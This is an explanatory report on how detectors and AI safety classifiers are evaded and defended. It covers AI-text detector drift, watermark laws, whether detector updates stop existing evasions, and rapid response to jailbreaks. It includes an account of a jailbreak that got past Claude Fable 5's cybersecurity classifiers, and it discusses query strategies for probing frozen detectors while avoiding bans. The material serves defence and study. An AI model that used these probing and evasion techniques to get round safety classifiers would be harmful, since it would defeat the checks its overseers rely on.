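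A detector trained on a given model version typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. For 18 of 20 new versions, detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. For the other two, they caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A detector frozen after training on GPT-4 alone caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards, while one frozen at Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by the much later Qwen3.8.

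A detector's age is a poor guide to how much it misses. A better guide is how much word use differs between the model it was trained on and the model it is meant to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of models used each word, and found that the more the two differed, the less well a detector trained on one recognised the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. In tests of two detectors, *LLMTrace* (2025) found no sign that text from more recent generators was harder to detect. It attributes the misses mainly to generators that the training data had covered poorly.

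Adding new models to a detector has a price. Nakajima and Mizuno tried running all 23 of their specialised detectors at once and flagging an abstract if any of them did. If their mistakes were independent, the share of human abstracts flagged would be

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%

The mistakes overlapped, so the actual share of human abstracts wrongly flagged was 11.9%, which is still about one in eight. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

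In the same study, the commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. For a customer, the release of Muse-Glimmer could thus weaken detection nearly as much as a good humanizer would.

New models and humanizers need different remedies. When a company releases a new model, a detector vendor can generate as many samples as it likes and knows that AI wrote all of them. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them, and Muse-Glimmer doesn't change in response to detectors. A vendor can also buy a subscription to a humanizer, as Masrour and colleagues did, but the humanizer's developers can test the retrained detector and change their service again.

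Vendors have more trouble obtaining recent text that they know people wrote. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), one trained detector estimated that AI had written 2.3% of the sentences in abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020, although people had written all of them. Because human writing had drifted, the detector wrongly attributed more of it to AI. The adversarial drift that Sethi and Kantardzic describe leaves acceptable inputs unchanged, but a frozen text detector can come to miss more AI text and also flag more human text.

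This also casts doubt on the low false positive rates above, because both studies measured them on old abstracts. When Karr and colleagues ran Pangram 3.2 on unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 14.9% of them, from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Some of those authors had no doubt used AI, but nobody can calculate the false positive rate on current writing without knowing how many.

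### Images, audio and video

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video. Forensic detectors look for traces that generation leaves in the file, much as text classifiers look for habits of wording. Both probably have the same trouble with unfamiliar generators. Repeated testing by attackers may be an even bigger threat to forensic detectors than to text classifiers, because people don't notice tiny changes to an image.

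The EU's code of practice on marking AI content (European Commission, 2026), published in June, says that forensic detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. It makes them optional and relies on marks that the generator adds. Most images, videos and recordings must carry two such marks: a digitally signed note in the metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata is easy to strip, but the watermark must survive ordinary handling such as compression, cropping and filming a screen. The provider must also assess how well the watermark resists deliberate removal.

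### Laws that require public detection tools

California and the EU now both require the companies behind AI generators to help the public recognise their output.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California's AI Transparency Act and the EU's marking and detection duties begin to apply |
| 30 September 2026 | California amends its Act with immediate effect |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU duties extend to generators that were on the market before August |
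| 1 January 2027 | California adds duties for large online platforms and sites that host AI generators |
| 2 February 2027 | EU deadline for making watermark detectors work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California adds duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative* reports the Californian phases for 2027 and 2028, and Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* reports the EU's February deadline.

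California's Act originally applied to generators with over a million monthly users and required them to provide an "AI detection tool", which Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes as free and public. The September amendment, Senate Bill 1000, removed the user threshold and renamed the tool a "disclosure verification tool". According to the bill's text on CalMatters' website (2026), the tool must tell users whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or recording. The new name is more accurate, since the tool doesn't have to recognise other companies' output or handle text. It must accept requests from other software as well as from people using a website. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a new violation.

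The EU's AI Act also covers text. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes as voluntary. Fines for breaking the Act reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Under the code, detection must be free, though small providers may charge for heavy use of their tools.

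### How many tests a public tool allows

California and the EU code both let providers limit how much evaders can test a detector. California allows reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse, and the code encourages rate limits. The code also lets providers reserve text watermark detection for verified experts, because it is less reliable. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups get unlimited free use, so providers have to check who they are.

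Privacy rules make these limits harder to enforce. In California, a provider may not require users to give more personal information than is strictly necessary. The EU code requires providers to delete submitted content immediately after checking it, though they may keep minimal data such as traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse. A provider can therefore slow down a busy address but may be unable to tell afterwards that someone submitted 50 slightly different copies of one picture. The code also lets providers publish their detector as software that users run themselves, and then nobody can count the tests.

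Someone who wants to remove the watermark from one picture may need only a few tests, which any usable public tool will allow. Limits on the number of tests are a bigger obstacle to someone who needs thousands of results to work out how the watermark works. That knowledge would stay valuable for a long time, because under the code a provider may retire a detector only if its replacement still recognises content marked earlier. If attackers learn to forge an old mark, they can keep adding it to genuine photographs to make them look AI-generated, and the provider can't simply stop recognising it.

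There are still good reasons to give the public access to detectors. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that fact-checkers have had to upload images by hand to each company's system, and that open access will let others build tools that check automatically. Independent researchers also need access to measure how well a detector works. Nakajima and Mizuno could show that Pangram missed four fifths of one model's rewrites only because they could send it more than 14,000 abstracts. The people most determined to evade text detectors already have humanizers and a leaderboard, so closing public tools would mainly hinder everyone else.

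### Disputed results

People can lose a grade or a publication because of a detector's mistake. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen one category of papers and rejected 178 without review. These were 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 5,000, probably none of the rejections was a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of current human writing, up to ten could have been mistakes.

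An author who contests a rejection needs to know which version produced the result, how often that version makes mistakes, and whether it gives the same result again. A school's appeal panel needs the same information, and so would a court, where the other side's expert should be able to repeat the test. Pangram numbers its versions, and Thai (2026) announced in *Introducing Pangram 3.2* that the company would publish a description of the model with each update. But the company announced version 3.2 on 27 February 2026 and retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September, so version 3.3.2 was in service for about seven months at most, and a university appeal can easily take longer.

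Testing a disputed text on the current version of a detector is a poor substitute for testing it on the old one. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A newer detector might therefore clear a student who had used an old model. It might also flag an essay that the earlier version had passed.

The EU code offers a partial solution for its own detection tools. Users can download a signed result that contains a timestamp, an identifier for the tool and a digital fingerprint of the file. This proves that the tool gave a particular answer on a particular day, but the code doesn't require the result to state the detector's version. To let anyone repeat the test, the vendor also has to keep the old version running. It could do so only for appeals, without leaving the version open to every customer and evader.

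A frozen detector repeats its mistakes, so getting the same result again doesn't show that the result is correct. Karr and colleagues argue that schools should never punish a student on a detector's score alone, and should also look at drafts and revision histories and ask the student to explain the work.

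## Whether a new version stops an existing evasion

When a provider replaces a detector, attackers lose access to the exact program they were studying. How much this sets them back depends on how the new version differs from the old one. A finished evasion stops working if the new version flags material that the old one passed, but if the evasion still works, the attacker is not set back. Replacement may also disrupt an unfinished search for an evasion. For example, what an attacker has learned about a linear detector's weights is useless if the next version's weights are unrelated.

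Many updates fall in between. Suppose an update moves each weight by up to 1% of its possible range. An attacker who wants to know each weight to within a millionth needs about 15 tests per feature instead of 20, because the old weights narrow the search. An attacker who can tolerate errors of 1% needs no new tests.

### The carry-over share

The carry-over share is the fraction of working evasions that survive an update:

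carry-over share = old evasions that also work on the new version / evasions that worked on the old version

To measure the carry-over share, the proportion of existing evasions that still work on a new version, a provider needs a collection of evasions from its own testers, its bounty programme and real incidents. It first runs each one on the old version to confirm that the detector misses it and that it still serves the attacker's purpose. It then submits the evasions unchanged to the new version, at the threshold customers will use. If 300 evasions work on the old version and 90 of them also work on the new one, the carry-over share is 30%.

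The result depends heavily on which evasions are in the stock. If 200 of the 300 are variations on one trick, an update that blocks only that trick cuts the carry-over share to 33%, although every other trick still works, so it is better to count techniques as well as individual inputs. The provider should also submit the original, undisguised material, because if the new version misses that too, the disguise does not explain the miss. Even if none of 100 sampled evasions survives, the true share could still be as high as 3%.

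The carry-over share doesn't count new weaknesses. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* cites work by Angioni and colleagues on negative flips, which are attacks that a model caught before an update and misses afterwards. Suppose the provider in the example also replays 700 attacks that the old version caught, and 14 of them now get through. The number of working attacks then falls from 300 to 104, which is the 90 that carried over plus these 14.

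Replaying old evasions only in their original form also leaves out the repairs attackers can make, so a provider that does this will overestimate how much an update has achieved. In the *REPLICANT* experiments on Android malware, attackers who could run a few more tests on a second classifier did much better than those who only resubmitted old evasions.

If 30% of evasions still worked after each update, 100 evasions would shrink to 30, then 9, then about 3. The real decline is probably slower, because evasions that survive one update tend to exploit weaknesses that the provider's updates don't affect.

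### Retraining on new data alone

The update that takes the least effort is to retrain the detector on recent material without adding any evasions. The same study of network intrusion detectors tested how well this works against an attacker whose knowledge is a day or two old. The three detectors were a standard neural network, a convolutional neural network and a linear support vector machine (SVM). The researchers retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the traffic collected so far.

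The attacker had full access to the first day's detectors and used their gradients to alter the test traffic. The study then measured how well this worked against those detectors and the next two days' detectors. The table shows the share of malicious traffic that the detectors missed under projected gradient descent, one of the three attacks tested.

| Detector | Same day | One day later | Two days later | Estimated carry-over after one day |
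|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% | 21% |
| Convolutional network | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 39% |
| Linear SVM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the second day's misses divided by the first day's. This ratio is valid only if the test traffic stayed the same, and it is too high if retraining caused any new misses.

One round of retraining stopped most of the evasions, but a second round did not always help further. The standard network missed slightly more attacks after two days than after one. After one day, the SVM handled the altered traffic as well as unaltered traffic, to three decimal places. This is surprising because its training data overlapped from day to day, so its weights should have stayed fairly similar. The set-up of the test may partly explain the result.

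The experiment also favoured the defender because the attacker never calculated new gradients. However, the attacker had the advantage of changing the detector's features directly, even though the result might not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

Gradient attacks are precise, so a small shift in the weights can make them fail. According to the study, simple blind changes, such as random padding, should survive retraining because they don't depend on the weights. Such changes are less reliable even before retraining. But if most real attackers use crude tricks, as Apruzzese and colleagues found for phishing, ordinary retraining may stop fewer of their evasions than the table suggests. This would fit the result in *REPLICANT*, where monthly drift updates barely hindered the attacker.

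### Training on simulated evasions

A provider can instead generate evasions itself and train the next version to catch them. Xu, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection* (2014), using 40 days of data with an average of 838 confirmed malicious websites and about 9,500 harmless ones a day. Their detector was a decision tree, which classifies a site by applying a series of tests to features such as the length of its address. It missed 0.79% of malicious sites when nobody was trying to evade it.

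The simulated attacker had a copy of the tree and two methods for deciding which features to change. With either method, the attacker needed to change only six or seven of the 124 features on average, and the tree then missed almost nine in ten malicious sites.

Xu and colleagues built a defence, which they call proactive training, by running an evasion method against their own tree and training eight more trees on the results. The new system flagged a site if the original tree flagged it or if a majority of all nine trees did. It therefore caught everything the original tree caught, so every miss in the table below is an evasion that also got past the original tree. The table gives results for the most effective training strategy, in which each new round of simulated evasions started from a random mixture of earlier ones.

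| Attacker's method | Missed by old tree | Missed after training on the same method | Carry-over | Missed after training on the other method | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87.6% | 3.7% | 4% | 48.2% | 55% |
| Second | 89.1% | 4.4% | 5% | 59.7% | 67% |

Proactive training stopped nearly all the evasions when the defender had guessed the attacker's method correctly, but fewer than half when the guess was wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the two methods often changing very different features.

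Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepared for the update by retraining copies of the detector and adjusting the sites over nine rounds. The new system missed 8% to 10% of sites if it had trained on the attacker's method. If it had not, it missed 27% or 70%, depending on which method the attacker used.

The new system's effect on false alarms is hard to judge. The old tree flagged 0.14% of harmless sites. When the defender's method matched the attacker's, the new system flagged 0.2% to 0.3% in tests without evasion and about 3% in tests with it. The attacker changed only malicious sites, so there is no obvious reason for false alarms to rise when an attack begins.

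### When both sides retrain

The attackers in these two studies could not respond to the updated detector. In *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026), both sides respond for several rounds. The detector belongs to a censor, who tries to recognise blocked applications from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. The NetGuise program pads and delays packets so that the connection resembles one from a particular permitted application.

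In each round, the researchers trained NetGuise from scratch and tested it against the censor's current detector. They then trained a new detector on the original data plus an equal amount of correctly labelled disguised traffic from that round. The table shows how often the detector mistook disguised traffic for the intended application.

| Times the detector had been retrained | NetGuise | Best older method |
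|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 17.8% |

Over successive rounds of retraining, NetGuise's success rate fell by 19.6 percentage points, then 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3, with each drop about half the previous one. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off at around 39%, however often the censor retrained.

Each row tests a newly trained evader against a newly trained detector, so these figures don't measure the share of old disguises that still evade the new detector. The old disguises might have done much worse. But each new detector trained only on the latest round's disguises, so a trick from the first round could start working again by the third if the detector no longer had any examples of it.

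The figures also come from tests in which NetGuise had access to all 30 packets before altering the first, which is impossible on a live connection. When it had to alter each packet as it arrived, its success rate against detectors that were never retrained averaged 33.2% on the same dataset and 5.6% on a dataset of mobile traffic. Wu and colleagues ran the retraining rounds only with all the packets available in advance, so a live evader would probably have ended well below 43.5%.

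Having the detector examine more packets reduced evasion faster than retraining it. When the censor examined 50 packets instead of 30, NetGuise's success rate dropped from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as much as it had over four rounds of retraining. At 100 packets it was 26.1%, and the detector remained just as accurate on ordinary traffic. However, NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets. An evader who knew about the change could have disguised more of the connection, so this comparison overstates the benefit of examining more packets.

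A similar test in the board game Go involved much stronger systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a program far better than any human player, in more than 97% of games. The adversary was a weak player in general, and it usually won by getting KataGo to misjudge a large circular group of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first was training that KataGo's developers had already done on positions from the known attack. For the second, the researchers alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them. For the third, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network. Some of these defences worked against the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries won 91%,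 81% and 78% of their games against the three systems. Most of the reliable new attacks were further variations on the circular group.

Replaying the old attacks would therefore have made some of the fixes look successful. A low carry-over share shows that attackers have to do some new work, but not how much. To estimate that, a provider has to pay people to attack the new version and compare the rate at which they find evasions with the rate for the old version.

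### Why versions share weaknesses

A new version of a detector usually has a lot in common with the old one, so it may miss the same attacks. If neither was trained on a kind of unwanted material, both may miss it. If both use the same features, neither can detect an attack that leaves those features looking normal. Labelling mistakes also persist, such as the unrecognised malware that counted as harmless in the *TESSERACT* collections. Self-training, as in *JailbreaksOverTime*, passes the old detector's misses on to the new one in the same way.

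Xu and colleagues point out that attackers can often collect the same public data as the provider and, if they also know how the provider trains its detector, can build a close copy of the next version without waiting for its release.

Randomised retraining is meant to make such copies less accurate. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (Machlica, Bartos and Sofka, 2017) describes a system evaluated on live traffic from more than 100 companies. It uses random forests, which combine many decision trees, trained with some randomness, into one score. Each training run produces different parameters and relies on different features. If someone finds a kind of malicious request that the system misses, Machlica and colleagues expect retraining to catch it without reducing accuracy. They give this as an argument for the design, not as a measurement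 of how many evasions still work after retraining.

A provider could train several candidates with different random choices and replay its stock of evasions on each to measure the carry-over share, the fraction that still work. It could then release the one with the lowest share among those that do equally well on ordinary material. That share would be slightly too optimistic because the candidate was chosen partly by luck, so the provider should check it on evasions not used in the selection. If all the candidates miss the same evasions, the problem lies in the data or the features, and another random run will not fix it.

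### Moving-target defences

A moving-target defence changes the detector repeatedly or picks one of several at random for each request. Attackers then can't be sure that two answers came from the same decision rule, which disrupts methods such as bisection. They can repeat each test and take the most common answer, but this uses up their query budget.

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) combined both ideas for image classifiers. Its system answers queries using a pool of models derived from one original, and it replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries. Replacing models by query count rather than by date makes sense if attackers need queries most. It is less useful for a busy public service, where ordinary customers might use up the limit within minutes and the provider would constantly need new models.

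Choosing at random can also backfire. Suppose a provider has ten detectors and an evasion fools three of them. If the provider picks a detector for each request, one attempt has a 30% chance of success, but an attacker who can submit the same material ten times has a chance of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

of getting it through at least once. With a single detector chosen from the ten and then frozen, the chance would have stayed at 30% however often the attacker tried. The provider can reduce this problem by always sending identical inputs to the same detector, though an attacker could get around that with trivial changes. It could also require all ten detectors to pass an input, but then it would have to accept the false alarms of all ten.

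Switching between detectors in the pool helps more when fewer evasions work on several of them, a property that *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) calls differential immunity. If every evasion that fools one detector fools them all, switching achieves nothing. Switching also inconveniences customers, because the same text may pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and nobody can reproduce a disputed result without knowing which detector gave it.

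### Rapid response

All these defences try to anticipate attacks or make them harder to plan. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) instead proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on blocking each new kind soon after it appears.

One example is rarely enough to train a classifier, so the developer uses a language model to write many similar jailbreaks, a step that Peng and colleagues call proliferation, and then trains the classifier on the whole collection. Of the five methods of this type that the researchers compared, the best fine-tuned an input classifier. Given one example of each jailbreaking strategy, it cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and that of jailbreaks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

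Those factors correspond to carry-over shares below 0.5% and below 7%. The gap between them resembles the one Xu and colleagues found but is much smaller. In both cases, the new version did best against attacks that resembled its generated training examples. The test covered a fixed list of strategies, so it could not measure how soon attackers would find one outside the list.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first attack. A provider can learn of a jailbreak from a bounty report or from its own monitoring, but an attacker who uses it sparingly may go undetected.

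Anthropic took much the same approach. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its announcement of stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, describes generating synthetic jailbreaks that resemble those people have discovered and training a new classifier on them. Since October 2026, the company's automated search for weaknesses has been able to supply examples before outsiders report any. The approach was tested publicly in June 2026, when the US government intervened over a single reported technique.

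### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

An emergency retirement means withdrawing or replacing a version before its announced shutdown because someone has evaded it. The best-documented recent case involves the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model |
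| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces a less restrictive biology classifier |

Three days after Fable 5 entered service, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get past its cybersecurity safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

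Anthropic would not have withdrawn the model on its own. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, reports that the government imposed export controls on the model after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and CNAS described its severity as unresolved on 26 June.

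Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the suspension prevented little harm from this technique, because an attacker could have got the same help from models that were still available. The government could reasonably have worried that the technique would also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic says it did not, but the company had an interest in that conclusion.

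The repair was a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so the carry-over share for that technique is below 1%. High blocking is expected from a classifier trained on a known attack, and Anthropic published no corresponding figure for variations on it. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

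When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. This makes sense if the aim is to protect only the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how large the increase was. The available figures describe the safeguards at launch, which were already strict. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's estimate that the system switched to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, including justified blocks.

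The diversion rate was probably higher for some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference in pass rates doesn't measure the effect of switching models.

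Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique reached only material of this kind. A provider can therefore make an evasion less valuable without stopping it, but legitimate users will have harmless requests blocked even when no one is attacking.

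The case gives only a rough idea of how quickly a provider can respond. Anthropic had a replacement ready within 18 days of the order, but that included reviewing the evidence with the government, so training the classifier may have taken much less. Attackers can take less than 18 days. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

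Anthropic has since said that it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and that it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Its draft severity scale, published after the model's return, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by comparing what they unlock with what other tools can already do. A technique that only finds a well-known old vulnerability would score 0 today, although it would have been serious before anyone knew of the vulnerability. On such a scale, an evasion can become less urgent as public knowledge and other tools advance, even if the detector doesn't change.

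A provider can also loosen a classifier once it has had time to refine it. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to another model. This classifier was separate from the one that blocked the Amazon technique, so the result doesn't show a similar improvement for coding users.

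Before releasing the new biology classifier, Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Such checks need to include old evasions as well as plain requests, because a jailbreak that failed when nearly every biology question was blocked might work again under narrower rules.

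## Limiting what attackers learn from a version in service

A provider can also make an unchanged detector harder to study by putting less information in each answer, delaying answers, allowing fewer tests, or refusing to answer people who seem to be probing it. Each measure also affects some honest customers.

### Hiding or rounding scores

In the linear example, hiding the scores made the search 20 times longer. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller benefit in tests on image classifiers. The table gives the median number of queries that the fastest attack of each kind needed.

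| Images | With scores | Labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 760 | 957 | 1.3 |
| German road signs | 2,994 | 3,968 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3,066 | 12,625 | 4.1 |

The ratios are rough because the two attacks measured distortion differently. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack needed 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 without.

Some customers need the scores to set their own thresholds or to decide which posts a human moderator should see first, so a provider might round the scores instead of withholding them. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1, an attacker can't see a change from 0.66 to 0.70. But the rounded score switches from 0.6 to 0.7 at 0.65, and the attacker can find that point by bisection, just as they would find the threshold. Rounded scores therefore give the attacker ten boundaries to look for, compared with one if the provider returns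 only a verdict, and can show whether a change that failed to evade the detector at least lowered the score.

An attacker who opens more accounts can get more labels from the detector, but can't see scores that the provider hides from all customers. If the provider shows scores only to verified customers, the attacker needs just one verified account to see them.

### Delaying the visible response

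Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), describe how Facebook denied attackers feedback. Their system checked everything users did on the site, about 25 billion actions a day in March 2011. They divide the contest with an attacker into four phases:

- Attack: Facebook hasn't noticed the attack yet.
- Detect: Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response.
- Defense: the response works, and the attacker hasn't realised.
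- Mutate: the attacker has realised and is looking for a way around it.

Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. To lengthen the Defense phase, it let suspected phishers see their own messages as if they had gone out, while hiding them from the recipients. An attacker with a second account can send it a test message and check whether it arrives. Stein and colleagues mention interfering with such tests but don't explain how. Hiding messages this way harms people whom Facebook wrongly suspects, because they keep writing messages that nobody receives and see no reason to appeal.

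In the phishing attack that Stein and colleagues describe in most detail, the attackers began with a few accounts and used each victim's account to reach more people. Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour, and its volume fell as the victims got their accounts back. Because attacks grew this fast, the researchers valued speed over accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Hiding its responses gave Facebook time to change the detector, which it still did continuously by loading new models and rules. Stein and colleagues don't measure how much hiding the responses slowed attackers.

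A text-moderation service can't delay its answers in this way, because the forum that calls it has to decide at once whether to publish a post. But the forum can delay what it shows the person who wrote it.

Delaying answers works best together with a limit on queries. If every answer takes a day, 20 rounds of bisection take 20 days and 20 queries. But an attacker who sends 1,023 evenly spaced mixtures on the same day can narrow the range as much as ten rounds of bisection would, so two such batches finish the search in two days with 2,046 queries.

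### Rate limits, identity checks and bans

A rate limit caps how many answers each account gets. Limits that suit ordinary customers are often too high to stop an attacker's search. X allows up to 2,400 posts a day from one account, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025). *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service at the time allowed 1,800 queries a minute, enough for 200,000 queries in under two hours. A much lower limit would shut out any large forum, unless the provider raised it for customers it trusted.

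Attackers open fake accounts in parallel to get around such limits, as Stein and colleagues saw at Facebook. An identity check, such as requiring a payment card or a phone number, makes each account more expensive. It also excludes honest people who have neither or won't share them. Attackers can avoid the check by stealing accounts that have already passed it. They can also get other people to solve puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. The Koobface malware showed Facebook's puzzles to the owners of infected computers and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved them, which many did.

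Bans make some queries more expensive than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that an attacker pays little for a query that the detector passes but may lose an account over one that it flags. They express the attacker's cost as

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

Debenedetti and colleagues tested existing label-only attacks on an image classifier, which flagged at least half of the queries. HopSkipJump, for example, used 1,752 queries, of which the classifier flagged 953. They then built attacks that drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, and used one of them to evade a commercial detector of explicit images. Their modified HopSkipJump, however, needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to cut the flagged ones by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. An attacker who avoids bans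 this way is much more likely to run into a rate limit.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This is convincing for a detector that rarely flags honest users, such as Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which flagged about 50 in every 100,000 exchanges. It is much less convincing for a moderation service. A busy forum sends the service thousands of toxic posts written by its users, so a high number of flags is weak evidence that the account belongs to an attacker.

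### A search needing 200,000 queries

Suppose an attacker needs 200,000 answers from one frozen version. Without bans, the time this takes depends on the limit per account and the number of accounts.

| Daily limit per account | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 days | 200 days | 20 days |
| 1,000 | 200 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| 5,000 | 40 days | 4 days | 0.4 days |

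The bottom row matches OpenAI's cap for free accounts on omni-moderation. At that limit, one account could finish the search more than four times in a 182-day deprecation window. At 100 queries a day, one account would need about three times the service life of OpenAI's old moderation model, but ten accounts would finish in less than a third of that service life.

Suppose the provider also bans accounts that look suspicious. For illustration, assume an account costs $1 if it needs an email address and $50 if it needs a verified payment card.

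| Average queries before a ban | Accounts lost | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | $20 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | $200 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 |

If the attacker replaces each banned account immediately, the search takes no longer than before. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, ten accounts in use and one ban per 1,000 queries, it still takes 20 days, but the attacker loses about ten accounts a day. An attacker who has 50 accounts and can't get more would receive only about 50,000 answers, a quarter of the number needed. Bans are therefore most effective when accounts are hard to replace, so they need to be combined with identity checks. The automated attack that UK AISI reported used three to four times as many queries as this example, on accounts exempt from bans.

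A cost of $10,000 would deter someone who wants to post one abusive message, but fifty people who shared the results would pay only $200 each.

A provider that bans users often will also ban some honest customers. If it wrongly bans someone once in every million honest queries and handles ten million a day, it bans ten honest customers daily.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Someone searching for an evasion usually submits many slight variations of the same input. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to find this pattern. A provider can add it to a frozen detector without retraining the detector.

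Chen and colleagues built the first system of this kind, for image classifiers, which keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network converts every image into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers even if someone has shifted or brightened one of them. When a new query arrives, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier ones. If their average distance from the new query is too small, it closes the account. An attacker therefore loses roughly one account for each detection while producing an altered image.

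| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, best version adapted to the defence | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

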